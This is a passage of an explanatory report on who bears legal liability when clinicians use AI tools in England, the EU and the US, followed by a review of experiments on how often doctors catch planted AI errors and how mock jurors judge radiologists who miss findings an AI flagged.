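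The UKJT concludes that existing English law can deal with harm from AI. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says a professional could be negligent for using an unsuitable tool, failing to check that it suits the task, not understanding it well enough, or failing to oversee its outputs. Reasonable care is therefore likely to include keeping a human in the loop, whatever regulators require.

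A professional could also be negligent for not using AI. The UKJT's example is a radiologist who does not use an AI system for finding tumours. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* limits the example to a system that is "extremely effective" and that the radiologist could have obtained at a reasonable cost. Few hospital radiologists buy their own software, so this criticism may apply more to the hospital.

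### Records that can decide a claim

Patients often struggle to prove why an AI tool produced a particular output. Courts can help when a defendant's failure to keep records caused the difficulty. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, and the court judged the worker's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The barrister Mandagere (2026) says in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) would consider the same approach if a professional should have written down a decision about an output's reliability.

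Berz notes that in *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant because they'd had no duty to keep it. Whether missing AI logs count against a hospital therefore depends a lot on whether the law or professional guidance required it to keep them. The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum, and negligence claims can take years to arise, so a hospital that deletes its logs at the first opportunity may be unable to show what the clinician saw.

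Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians who use chatbots record why they chose the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This would add to the work of checking AI answers, because clinicians would have to document the answers they accept as well as the ones they override.

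### The hospital's own liability

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay only when an employee was at fault, so it can't cover a fault in the tool alone. Whittaker, a member of the UKJT's expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for AI because it isn't a legal person.

Hospitals also owe patients a non-delegable duty, which they can't pass on to anyone else. The UKJT gives the example of an NHS trust, the body that runs a group of NHS hospitals, using a company's diagnostic tool. The trust can't defend itself by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has taken on. A&O Shearman reads the UKJT's statement to mean that the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust could then ask the developer to contribute under a 1978 law.

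If courts accept this, a patient could win compensation without anyone blaming the doctor. But they may not go that far, because they have usually applied non-delegable duties where a contractor was careless, and a tool might fail even though its developer, the hospital and the doctor all took reasonable care. A patient could also sue the hospital for its own negligence, such as failing to train staff on the tool.

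The hospital's duty is relevant to the most prominent recent statement of doctors' fears, *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), by the Medical Protection Society (MPS). The MPS defends more than 300,000 doctors, dentists and other health professionals against claims, so it has a direct interest in who pays. It warns that doctors could be "wholly liable" for following a wrong AI suggestion and could face negligence allegations for rejecting a correct one.

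MPS illustrates the risk with two invented cases. In the first, an AI system recommends more warfarin, a blood thinner, for a woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP follows the advice and she has a serious bleed. In the second, an AI tool finds nothing on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by this, misses a lung cancer. A later review of the image finds an abnormality that should have prompted more tests.

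Both doctors had some chance to notice the error. The GP should have known that a stomach upset can affect warfarin treatment, and the radiologist had the X-ray in front of them. A court could find them negligent under the ordinary rules, although that wouldn't make it fair for the developer to pay nothing. A hidden fault like the one in Price's X-ray algorithm would illustrate the liability sink better, but the doctor would also have a better defence under *Bolam* in that case.

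In New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, MPS's deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, says the cost would fall on the NHS and on clinicians in private practice who arrange their own cover. MPS says it may take years to learn how many AI claims there will be. The health department told Pulse (2026), a magazine for GPs, that it would review the report and that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on AI liability.

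### Why patients seldom sue the developer

The UKJT thinks the maker of a narrow AI tool, such as one that reads scans, could owe patients a duty of care under English law if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The maker of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty, because it can't easily foresee every use. A doctor who asks a general chatbot a clinical question may therefore have nobody further up the supply chain to share liability with.

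Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm. By the same reasoning, requiring a clinician to approve each output may reduce the developer's liability as well as the risk to patients.

Even after establishing that the developer owed a duty, the patient has to show what the developer did wrong. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the fault very hard to predict. Capsticks' *AI Arriving?* predicts that patients will need several kinds of expert and will struggle to obtain commercially sensitive information. The UKJT suggests that experts could run experiments on the system, comparing different inputs or safeguards, to work out what caused the harm. These experiments cost money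 and may not work if the developer has since updated the model. Suing the doctor is simpler, since another doctor can give evidence about what a competent one would have done.

Under product liability law, a patient harmed by a defective product can sometimes claim against its producer without proving carelessness. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs these claims, but it probably doesn't cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co therefore think a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product but a chatbot might not. Lawton and colleagues add that courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, which leaves out later updates and learning, and that producers can defend themselves by citing the state of scientific knowledge at the time.

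These gaps in the law can leave a patient without compensation, which is a different problem from the one MPS stresses. Clyde & Co expect a negligence claim against a doctor to fail if the doctor reasonably relied on a tool whose output was wrong. If the patient can't use product liability either, and the hospital's own duty doesn't apply, nobody in the chain pays.

### Software as a product in Britain and the EU

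The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 and set out its provisional proposals in *Product liability*. It expects to send final recommendations to Parliament in late 2027, so British patients will wait some time for any change.

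The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI supplied on its own, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, so a hospital's older tool stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. MPS expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland under the UK's post-Brexit arrangements, which could give a patient in Belfast a claim that a patient in Liverpool lacks.

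| | Great Britain now | Law Commission's provisional proposals | EU revised directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplied as software alone | Probably not a product | A product | A product |
| Changes after sale | Largely ignored | Clearer liability for substantial modifications | Unsafe updates and later learning can count |
| Help with proof | Patient must prove the defect | Court may presume a defect in exceptionally difficult cases, unless the producer disproves it | Court may presume a defect or its causal role if proof is excessively difficult and the point is at least probable |
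| Who can be liable | Mainly producers and importers | Adds online marketplaces and other intermediaries | Includes software developers, importers and some online marketplaces |

Under the directive, a producer can't use a contract to avoid liability to the patient. It also can't reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that a doctor should have caught the defect, although it may still seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital under national law. A negligent doctor remains liable, but the patient can also sue the producer, which is likely to be able to pay.

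A wrong output doesn't prove a defect, though. Berz observes that even validated systems produce false positives and false negatives. If a tool misses one cancer in ten, as its maker said it would, a patient whose cancer it missed may struggle to show that the tool was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Repeated failures of the same kind would be better evidence, but the developer or the hospital is more likely than the patient to have it.

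The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, with presumptions to help people prove negligence claims over AI, but it has since withdrawn the draft. The withdrawal matters less for decision support than for autonomous systems, because the draft assumed that negligence by a doctor acting on AI advice was no harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Berz thinks this assumption was wrong, because hidden biases and spurious correlations can make it unrealistic to expect a clinician to question the advice.

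### US malpractice and the learned intermediary

American malpractice law is broadly similar. A patient must usually show, with expert evidence, that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field and that this caused the harm. Courts in some states largely accept what doctors customarily do, while others let the jury decide whether the custom was reasonable. Where custom counts heavily, it is legally safer for a doctor to ignore a tool when few colleagues use it and to follow it once most of them rely on it.

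Juries decide many of the cases that reach trial, so researchers have tested how mock jurors react to doctors who reject AI advice. Many American doctors work in hospitals as independent contractors, so a hospital may avoid vicarious liability for them more easily than an NHS trust can for its employees.

American scholars have disagreed about where the standard is heading. Berz quotes a 2019 article by Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted that malpractice law would require the use of machines in some fields once they were demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. She also cites a 2024 chapter by Price and colleagues, who left the courts and others to work out how far doctors should defer to AI.

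Developers may benefit from the learned-intermediary doctrine, which most states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices. The manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by giving the doctor an adequate warning, because the doctor can weigh the risks for each patient. If the thyroid tool's developer warned doctors that the tool often mistakes a certain kind of cyst for cancer, a patient with such a cyst couldn't sue the developer for failing to warn her personally. If the doctor ignored the warning, her claim would be against the doctor.

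The doctrine doesn't excuse a defective design, and it protects only manufacturers who give a proper warning. In the Canadian case *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), which the UKJT cites on how a doctor and a supplier might share liability, a patient's breast implant ruptured, and the manufacturer hadn't told surgeons all it knew about the risk of rupture. The court held that a manufacturer can rely on the doctor as intermediary only if the doctor's knowledge comes close to its own. AI developers usually know far more than doctors about their training data and test results. A court that took the Canadian approach could deny them the doctrine's protection unless they shared that knowledge. But a less demanding court might accept a long list of vague warnings and leave the clinician answerable for risks they couldn't act on.

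### When a doctor may, must or must not rely on AI

Berz denies that a machine's greater accuracy alone obliges a doctor to follow it, but she also explains what would create that obligation. She separates the decision to use a tool from the decision to follow one of its outputs, and sets conditions for each.

A doctor may use a tool if regulators have approved it, the patient has given valid consent and its use is clinically sound. Patients should know if the tool plays a meaningful part in their care, but they don't need to know how its algorithm works. If a tool is known to be less reliable for a group the patient belongs to, the doctor may also have to disclose that. A doctor must not use a tool when using it would fall below the standard of care, for example because it lacks approval or was never meant for that kind of patient. Doctors also should not follow an output blindly when it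 has no intelligible rationale or the patient's other results contradict it.

A duty to use the tool arises only if a respected institution has also endorsed it and its makers have disclosed enough about its purpose, data and limits. Berz's main example of such an institution is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. Once these conditions hold, a doctor who doesn't use the tool must explain why. Acceptable reasons include that the tool was unavailable, that the patient refused it, or that the patient differed from the people it was designed for, but unease isn't a good enough reason.

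To follow a particular output, the doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it. The screen might show which features of a nodule raised its score, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. The doctor would then have to at least seriously consider a high-confidence output from an endorsed tool, and would need a clinical reason to reject it.

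Berz ties these duties to institutions because an individual doctor can't assess an AI system's architecture or statistics. NICE can examine a tool's evidence, cost and performance in different settings, and English courts already use its guidance to judge what competent doctors do. Doctors also need transparency because they can't tell from a general recommendation whether a tool suits a particular patient, who may belong to a group for which it works badly, and a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one using it.

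Her example of breast screening shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead. About 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it flags 9 of the 10 who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who don't, so only about 9% of the flagged women (9 of 98) have cancer. A doctor who hears "90%" and assumes that a flagged woman almost certainly has cancer has misunderstood the result. She still needs further tests, because the flag has raised her chance of cancer from 1% to 9%.

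The framework would protect doctors from having to follow a tool they can't question, but it has drawbacks. NICE may take years to endorse a tool, and developers can update it before or after endorsement. A patient harmed because a doctor ignored an excellent tool that NICE had not endorsed would have a weaker claim. Berz also relies heavily on explanations, while acknowledging that they can overwhelm clinicians. A highlighted patch on a scan may show which area influenced the software's output without showing whether the output was right.

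Berz's conditions are also stricter than those in the UKJT's radiologist example, which mentions the tool's effectiveness and cost but not endorsement. The difference may be small in practice, since a court would want evidence that competent radiologists use the tool, and NICE guidance would be good evidence. Her article doesn't cover generative AI, so it's unclear how her conditions would apply to the chatbots, summaries and scribes that American doctors use more than they use diagnostic tools.

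### One thyroid nodule, two lawsuits

Suppose the endocrinologist in the thyroid case, who disagrees with the tool's cancer flag, works for an NHS trust in England. Regulators have approved the tool, but NICE hasn't endorsed it.

In the first version, she follows a flag that is wrong. The biopsy is inconclusive, so a surgeon removes half the thyroid, damaging a nerve and leaving the patient permanently hoarse. The patient sues over the decision to biopsy. The doctor would win if a responsible body of endocrinologists, having seen both the image and the flag, would have ordered a biopsy on logical grounds. Her defence would be weaker if the image clearly showed a cyst that should be left alone under the guidelines, and her only reason for deferring to the tool was that its result differed from her own judgment.

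If the doctor was negligent, the trust is vicariously liable. If she wasn't, the patient could argue that the trust breached its non-delegable duty by providing a faulty diagnosis. One false alarm wouldn't establish a fault in the tool, but evidence that an update had doubled its false alarms might. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. In England, the patient might have trouble suing the developer directly if the tool is separate software. In an EU country, if the tool had reached the market after 9 December 2026, the patient could bring a product liability claim and ask the court to presume a defect if proving one was excessively difficult. In the US, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice and perhaps also sue the developer. The developer might respond that it had warned the doctor about false alarms.

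In the second version, the endocrinologist overrides the flag, but the flag is right. A year and a half later, the cancer has spread. She has no general duty to obey the tool, so the court asks whether a responsible body of endocrinologists who knew about the flag would have left the nodule alone. Her record would help her if it noted that the nodule was entirely fluid-filled and had none of the usual signs of cancer, but not if it showed only a dismissed alert. If NICE had endorsed the tool and the screen had explained the flag, Berz would expect her to give a clinical reason for rejecting it.

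The patient must also prove that earlier treatment would probably have improved her outcome. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly, so she might prove the doctor's negligence but still lose, or receive little compensation. In the US, a jury might decide the same questions knowing that the AI was right.

In the second version, the tool found the cancer, so the developer has done nothing wrong and the patient has no defective product to complain about in England, the EU or the US. That leaves the doctor and the hospital as the main defendants. Product liability reform gives patients someone else to sue when a doctor follows an incorrect flag, but it doesn't help a doctor who overrides a correct one. It could therefore make following the tool legally safer than disagreeing with it, even for a doctor who has good reason to disagree.

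## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Negligence law and the rules on decision support both assume that a careful clinician can catch at least some of an AI tool's mistakes. Researchers test this by giving clinicians AI outputs with deliberate errors and counting how many they miss.

In one of the best-known early experiments, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hundreds of clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute breathing problems in hospital patients, with help from an AI model that had been deliberately and systematically biased. The clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points, according to *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, Dovetail's essay on designing medical software. Explanations of the model's output did not restore their accuracy, which was a problem for regulators who had expected transparency to let clinicians spot a bad model. But the study came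 before chatbots were common in clinics, and a chatbot can explain its output in sentences and answer follow-up questions.

### Planted errors in chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

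Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, or ignore them and use ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians saw unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors graded the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

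Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given flawed advice still named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases. Most of the errors, then, did not lead to a wrong leading diagnosis, because the physician either noticed the error or never opened the recommendation.

The trial compared bad AI advice with good and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians given bad advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI support pushed accuracy below what they achieved unaided, while correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (That figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability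 of more than 10% can't rise tenfold.) The paper also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Both findings are worrying for the use of chatbots like OpenEvidence, which clinicians often consult about matters outside their specialty.

In a vignette, the doctor reads a finished summary of the case instead of gathering the information from a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which a voice-based assistant made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming their first ideas. The results also included a sign of overreliance. Xu and colleagues' hypothesis, that a fluent early answer narrows the range of diagnoses a doctor considers, applies most directly to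 tools of this kind.

### Dangerous replies that doctors sent

Doctors appear to catch fewer errors in routine work, such as answering portal messages, than in diagnosing difficult cases, which invites more concentration. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* covers a simulation in which researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients.

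Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Together, the doctors caught at most 28 of 80 errors (35%), well below the 60% in the earlier invented example of checking 1,000 outputs.

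Only five doctors noticed the problem with the reply about the child. The reply gave generic advice on stomach viruses and was dangerous because of what it left out. To notice such an omission, a doctor has to read the patient's message and decide what it means before looking at the draft, which uses up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

Of 20 practising doctors, 15 let the reply through, which suggests that giving doctors a draft to review contributed to the mistake, as well as the individual doctor. In a lawsuit over the child, an expert witness could easily say that any competent doctor recognises ketoacidosis, but that may be true of a doctor who reads the message without a draft.

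In a survey after the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, so a hospital that evaluated this tool by asking its doctors would probably have kept it.

The study was small, used fictitious patients, and had no comparison group of doctors writing replies from scratch, some of whom would presumably have missed the ketoacidosis too. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors might do worse in practice, since 4 bad drafts in 18 is a high error rate for a product in daily use. More than 100 US health systems already use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes. Bitterman, who co-wrote an earlier study of drafted replies, considers a human in the loop essential but not sufficient, and warns in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative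 AI in patient messaging systems* that providers could miss more errors as they come to rely on these models.

### Rejecting advice that was right

A clinician can also make the result worse by overriding a correct output. One experiment on mammograms can be used to estimate both failures in the same people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

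| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Overall for the 40 mammograms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The middle columns show the study's results, and the last column is their average, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists scored lower than that, and the very experienced ones scored about the same.

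Automation bias explains only part of this. Even when the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose a different rating nearly one time in five. The very experienced radiologists rejected about as many correct suggestions as they corrected wrong ones. Some of the rejections may have been trivial, since readers can reasonably differ over neighbouring points on the scale. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, a very high rate that should have favoured the humans, because a reviewer can contribute more when there are more errors to find.

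Doctors also seem to leave a lot of good advice unused when the AI is real. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 residents (doctors still in specialist training). One group could use a language model alongside conventional resources such as reference works, and the other had only the conventional resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes.

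The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with the model took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, which wasn't a significant difference either. But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which discusses the trial, reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Its score was therefore roughly 90%.

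Physicians would have gained far more than two points by copying the model's best answers. Some may have read correct diagnoses and rejected them, while others may have asked the chatbot narrower questions than the researchers did, or hardly used it. Whatever the reason, access to a model that diagnosed better than they did barely improved their diagnoses.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a trial in which physicians with a language model did significantly better on management decisions, such as choosing treatments and weighing risks, than physicians with conventional resources. However, the physicians with the model did no better than the model alone.

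### How good a reviewer has to be

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that makes it harder to assume that giving a human the final say is valuable. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in stages, selecting questions about the patient's history, ordering tests, and revising its hypotheses as the results come in. A component called an orchestrator directs a simulated panel of clinical experts (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

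Researchers tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 unusually hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a separate set of more typical emergency department cases. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, while physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

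Little of the accuracy depends on the orchestrator. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, found that OpenAI's o3 model alone solved 78.6% of the hard cases, with tests costing an estimated $7,850. MAI-DxO solved 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. The orchestrator made a bigger difference to some other companies' models, but the o3 result means a general-purpose chatbot can already diagnose cases like these far more accurately than the doctor checking it.

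The study compared the AI system with physicians working separately, so it doesn't measure what happens when a physician reviews the system's answer. But we can use its figures to estimate how accurate a reviewer would have to be to improve on the system's results. In 100 of the hard cases, the system gets about 83 right and 17 wrong. If the reviewer corrected 36% of the wrong ones, the same share of cases that physicians solved by themselves, that would fix about six diagnoses. Wrongly overriding six of the 83 correct ones, or about 7%, would cancel the benefit. For the emergency cases, the equivalent limit is about 12%. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment rejected correct suggestions about 18% of the time, although they were choosing a rating on a scale, which is a different task from making a diagnosis.

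As in the earlier example of checking 1,000 outputs, the limit is stricter when the AI is more accurate and looser when the errors caught are much more serious than the errors introduced.

The 36% is a guess. It is too high if the cases the AI gets wrong are also harder than average for doctors, and too low if doctors and the AI tend to get different cases wrong.

So the information a clinician can add matters as much as how often they are right. An endocrinologist who examines the patient's neck has information that the thyroid tool lacks. In Microsoft's simulation, all the evidence was in the case file, and the physicians had no patient to observe. They also couldn't consult colleagues or specialists, as they would with a case this hard. The study therefore left out some of the best reasons for giving a doctor the final say.

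Many published studies don't measure whether the doctor adds anything to the AI. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. About 86% of all the studies in the review had positive results, typically because clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it. Clinicians with AI can do better than clinicians without it and still do worse than the AI alone. The review cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams seldom do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

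Combining clinicians with AI does seem to work for some tasks. One study in the review found that AI support for detecting bleeding in the brain performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists. In other studies, AI helped junior doctors find hip fractures on X-rays. In both tasks, clinicians can check the AI's answer by looking at the image again.

AI has outperformed physicians on real cases as well as invented ones. In a *Science* study earlier in 2026, OpenAI's o1 model, already old by then, did better than physicians on a range of reasoning tasks that included real emergency department cases. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) concludes from the study that such models may offer good second opinions, especially early in a patient's care when little information is available, but should remain an aid to doctors until prospective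 studies have tested them.

### Explanations, warnings, training and deciding first

Since Jabbour's experiment, the evidence on explanations has become more mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several explanation formats on physicians diagnosing radiology cases. Physicians were better at identifying and correcting the model's errors when it set out the reasoning behind its diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy, but 22, including some of the same studies, found that some formats overloaded clinicians or led them to rely on the AI too much.

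One plausible reason for the difference is that only some explanations give the clinician something to check. If the thyroid tool reports that a nodule has a solid part, the endocrinologist can look for it on the scan. A confident paragraph about the overall pattern of risk gives her nothing to look for and may only make the answer more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* raised the possibility that fluent language worsens automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly.

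A warning can help clinicians see which outputs to check more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician evaluated six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others first learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, then saw a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour beside each recommendation.

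Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers the three sound recommendations as well as the three flawed ones, so any harm from doubting good advice was smaller than the benefit. False warnings would matter much more if one recommendation in fifty were flawed instead of one in two. The physicians who got warnings received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

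Qazi and colleagues produced the traffic light by averaging ratings from three other language models, made by different companies. More AI therefore directed the physicians' attention, which may be a sensible use of AI but weakens the trial as evidence for the physicians' own vigilance. If three models can detect a bad recommendation, a hospital could hold it back before any doctor sees it. The test may also have been easier for the other models than real use would be. Researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. In real use, models trained on much the same medical literature may make some of the same natural mistakes.

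Training has weaker support as a remedy. Every physician in the 2025 Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores considerably. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. But a hospital can't treat a training certificate as proof that its staff will catch errors.

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI output is a natural response to Xu and colleagues' hypothesis. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* examined how physicians respond to AI advice after they have already made a decision. The physicians were willing to change their decisions, and their accuracy improved. This answers one objection to deciding first, that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis will stick to it even when the AI is right. It doesn't show that deciding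 first protects them against wrong advice.

Deciding first also means that the doctor does the whole job before getting any help. That is reasonable for a thyroid scan, where the endocrinologist has to look at the image anyway. It makes little sense for an AI scribe, because a doctor who has already written the note no longer needs a draft. However, a hospital that records doctors' decisions before and after they see the AI output can count how often the changes were for the better. Individual doctors may be less keen on this record, since in a lawsuit it could show that they abandoned a correct decision.

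### From simulated cases to real patients

The share of wrong outputs that clinicians corrected ranged from about 20% among inexperienced radiologists to perhaps 60% among the trained physicians in Pakistan, who had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The doctors editing messages were nearer the bottom of that range. Clinicians therefore catch some AI errors but miss many, and a hospital can't assume that a catch rate measured on one task will hold for another. Most participants missed some errors, so the results also undermine the idea that missing one is in itself a sign of carelessness.

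Catch rates in real clinics could be lower than these. The experiments used error rates between 22% and 50%, and rarer errors are easier to miss. Participants also know that researchers will assess their work, while a doctor clearing an inbox at the end of a shift has no such reminder and less time.

On the other hand, clinical care offers more than one chance to catch a mistake. A pharmacist may query the misspelt medicine, and the parent of a child with ketoacidosis may ring back when the child gets worse. Doctors can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could harm a real person. An experiment that ends when the doctor presses "send" counts an error as missed even if someone would have caught it an hour later. A session of an hour or so also can't measure how months of use change a clinician's attention or unaided skill.

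Trials with real patients have so far addressed slightly different questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some physicians saw patients with help from a chatbot called PreA. To check whether these physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a program to tell their notes from those of physicians without PreA. The program did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

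The PreA study presents this as compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The evidence is reassuring but weaker than that, because if PreA usually wrote what a physician would have written anyway, copying it would leave no trace in the notes. The comparison also did not measure how often physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes. Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care, so they would have to find naturally occurring errors and trace what the clinician did with each one.

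Few studies measure what happens to patients. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, only four measured clinical outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, starting with triage in emergency department waiting rooms. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. This is a good way to find out which is right more often, but it won't show whether physicians who see the system's answer and have the final say improve it or make it worse.

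## Experiments on how jurors judge clinicians who use AI

A US jury judging a doctor who overrode a correct AI output probably won't hear about the times that doctor was right to override the same tool. Few such cases have reached a verdict, so researchers give members of the public a short written case and ask them to judge it as jurors would.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published the most detailed of these experiments in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025. About half of their 1,334 US adult participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the rest about one who missed a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* stresses that the participants were "only everyday people", not radiologists.

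Each participant read one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the tool was wrong. They read either that 1% of the scans it cleared contained the abnormality or that half of its flags were false alarms. Everyone then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who said no, and so sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

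| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; half its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist misses the abnormality in every version. When the AI had correctly flagged it, the share of participants siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, that share was not reliably lower unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed an abnormality.

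Jurors were already hard on missed findings before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is "not easy to convince them" that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. Hindsight partly explains this reaction. But an AI flag arrives before the harm and gives a radiologist who sees it a reason to look again, so the mock jurors weren't simply being unfair.

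Bernstein suspects that people also tend to think "AI is magic", and that seeing error rates corrects this. Disclosing the false alarms lowered the share siding with the patient by 24 percentage points for the bleed. For the cancer, the share fell by less than 6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group.

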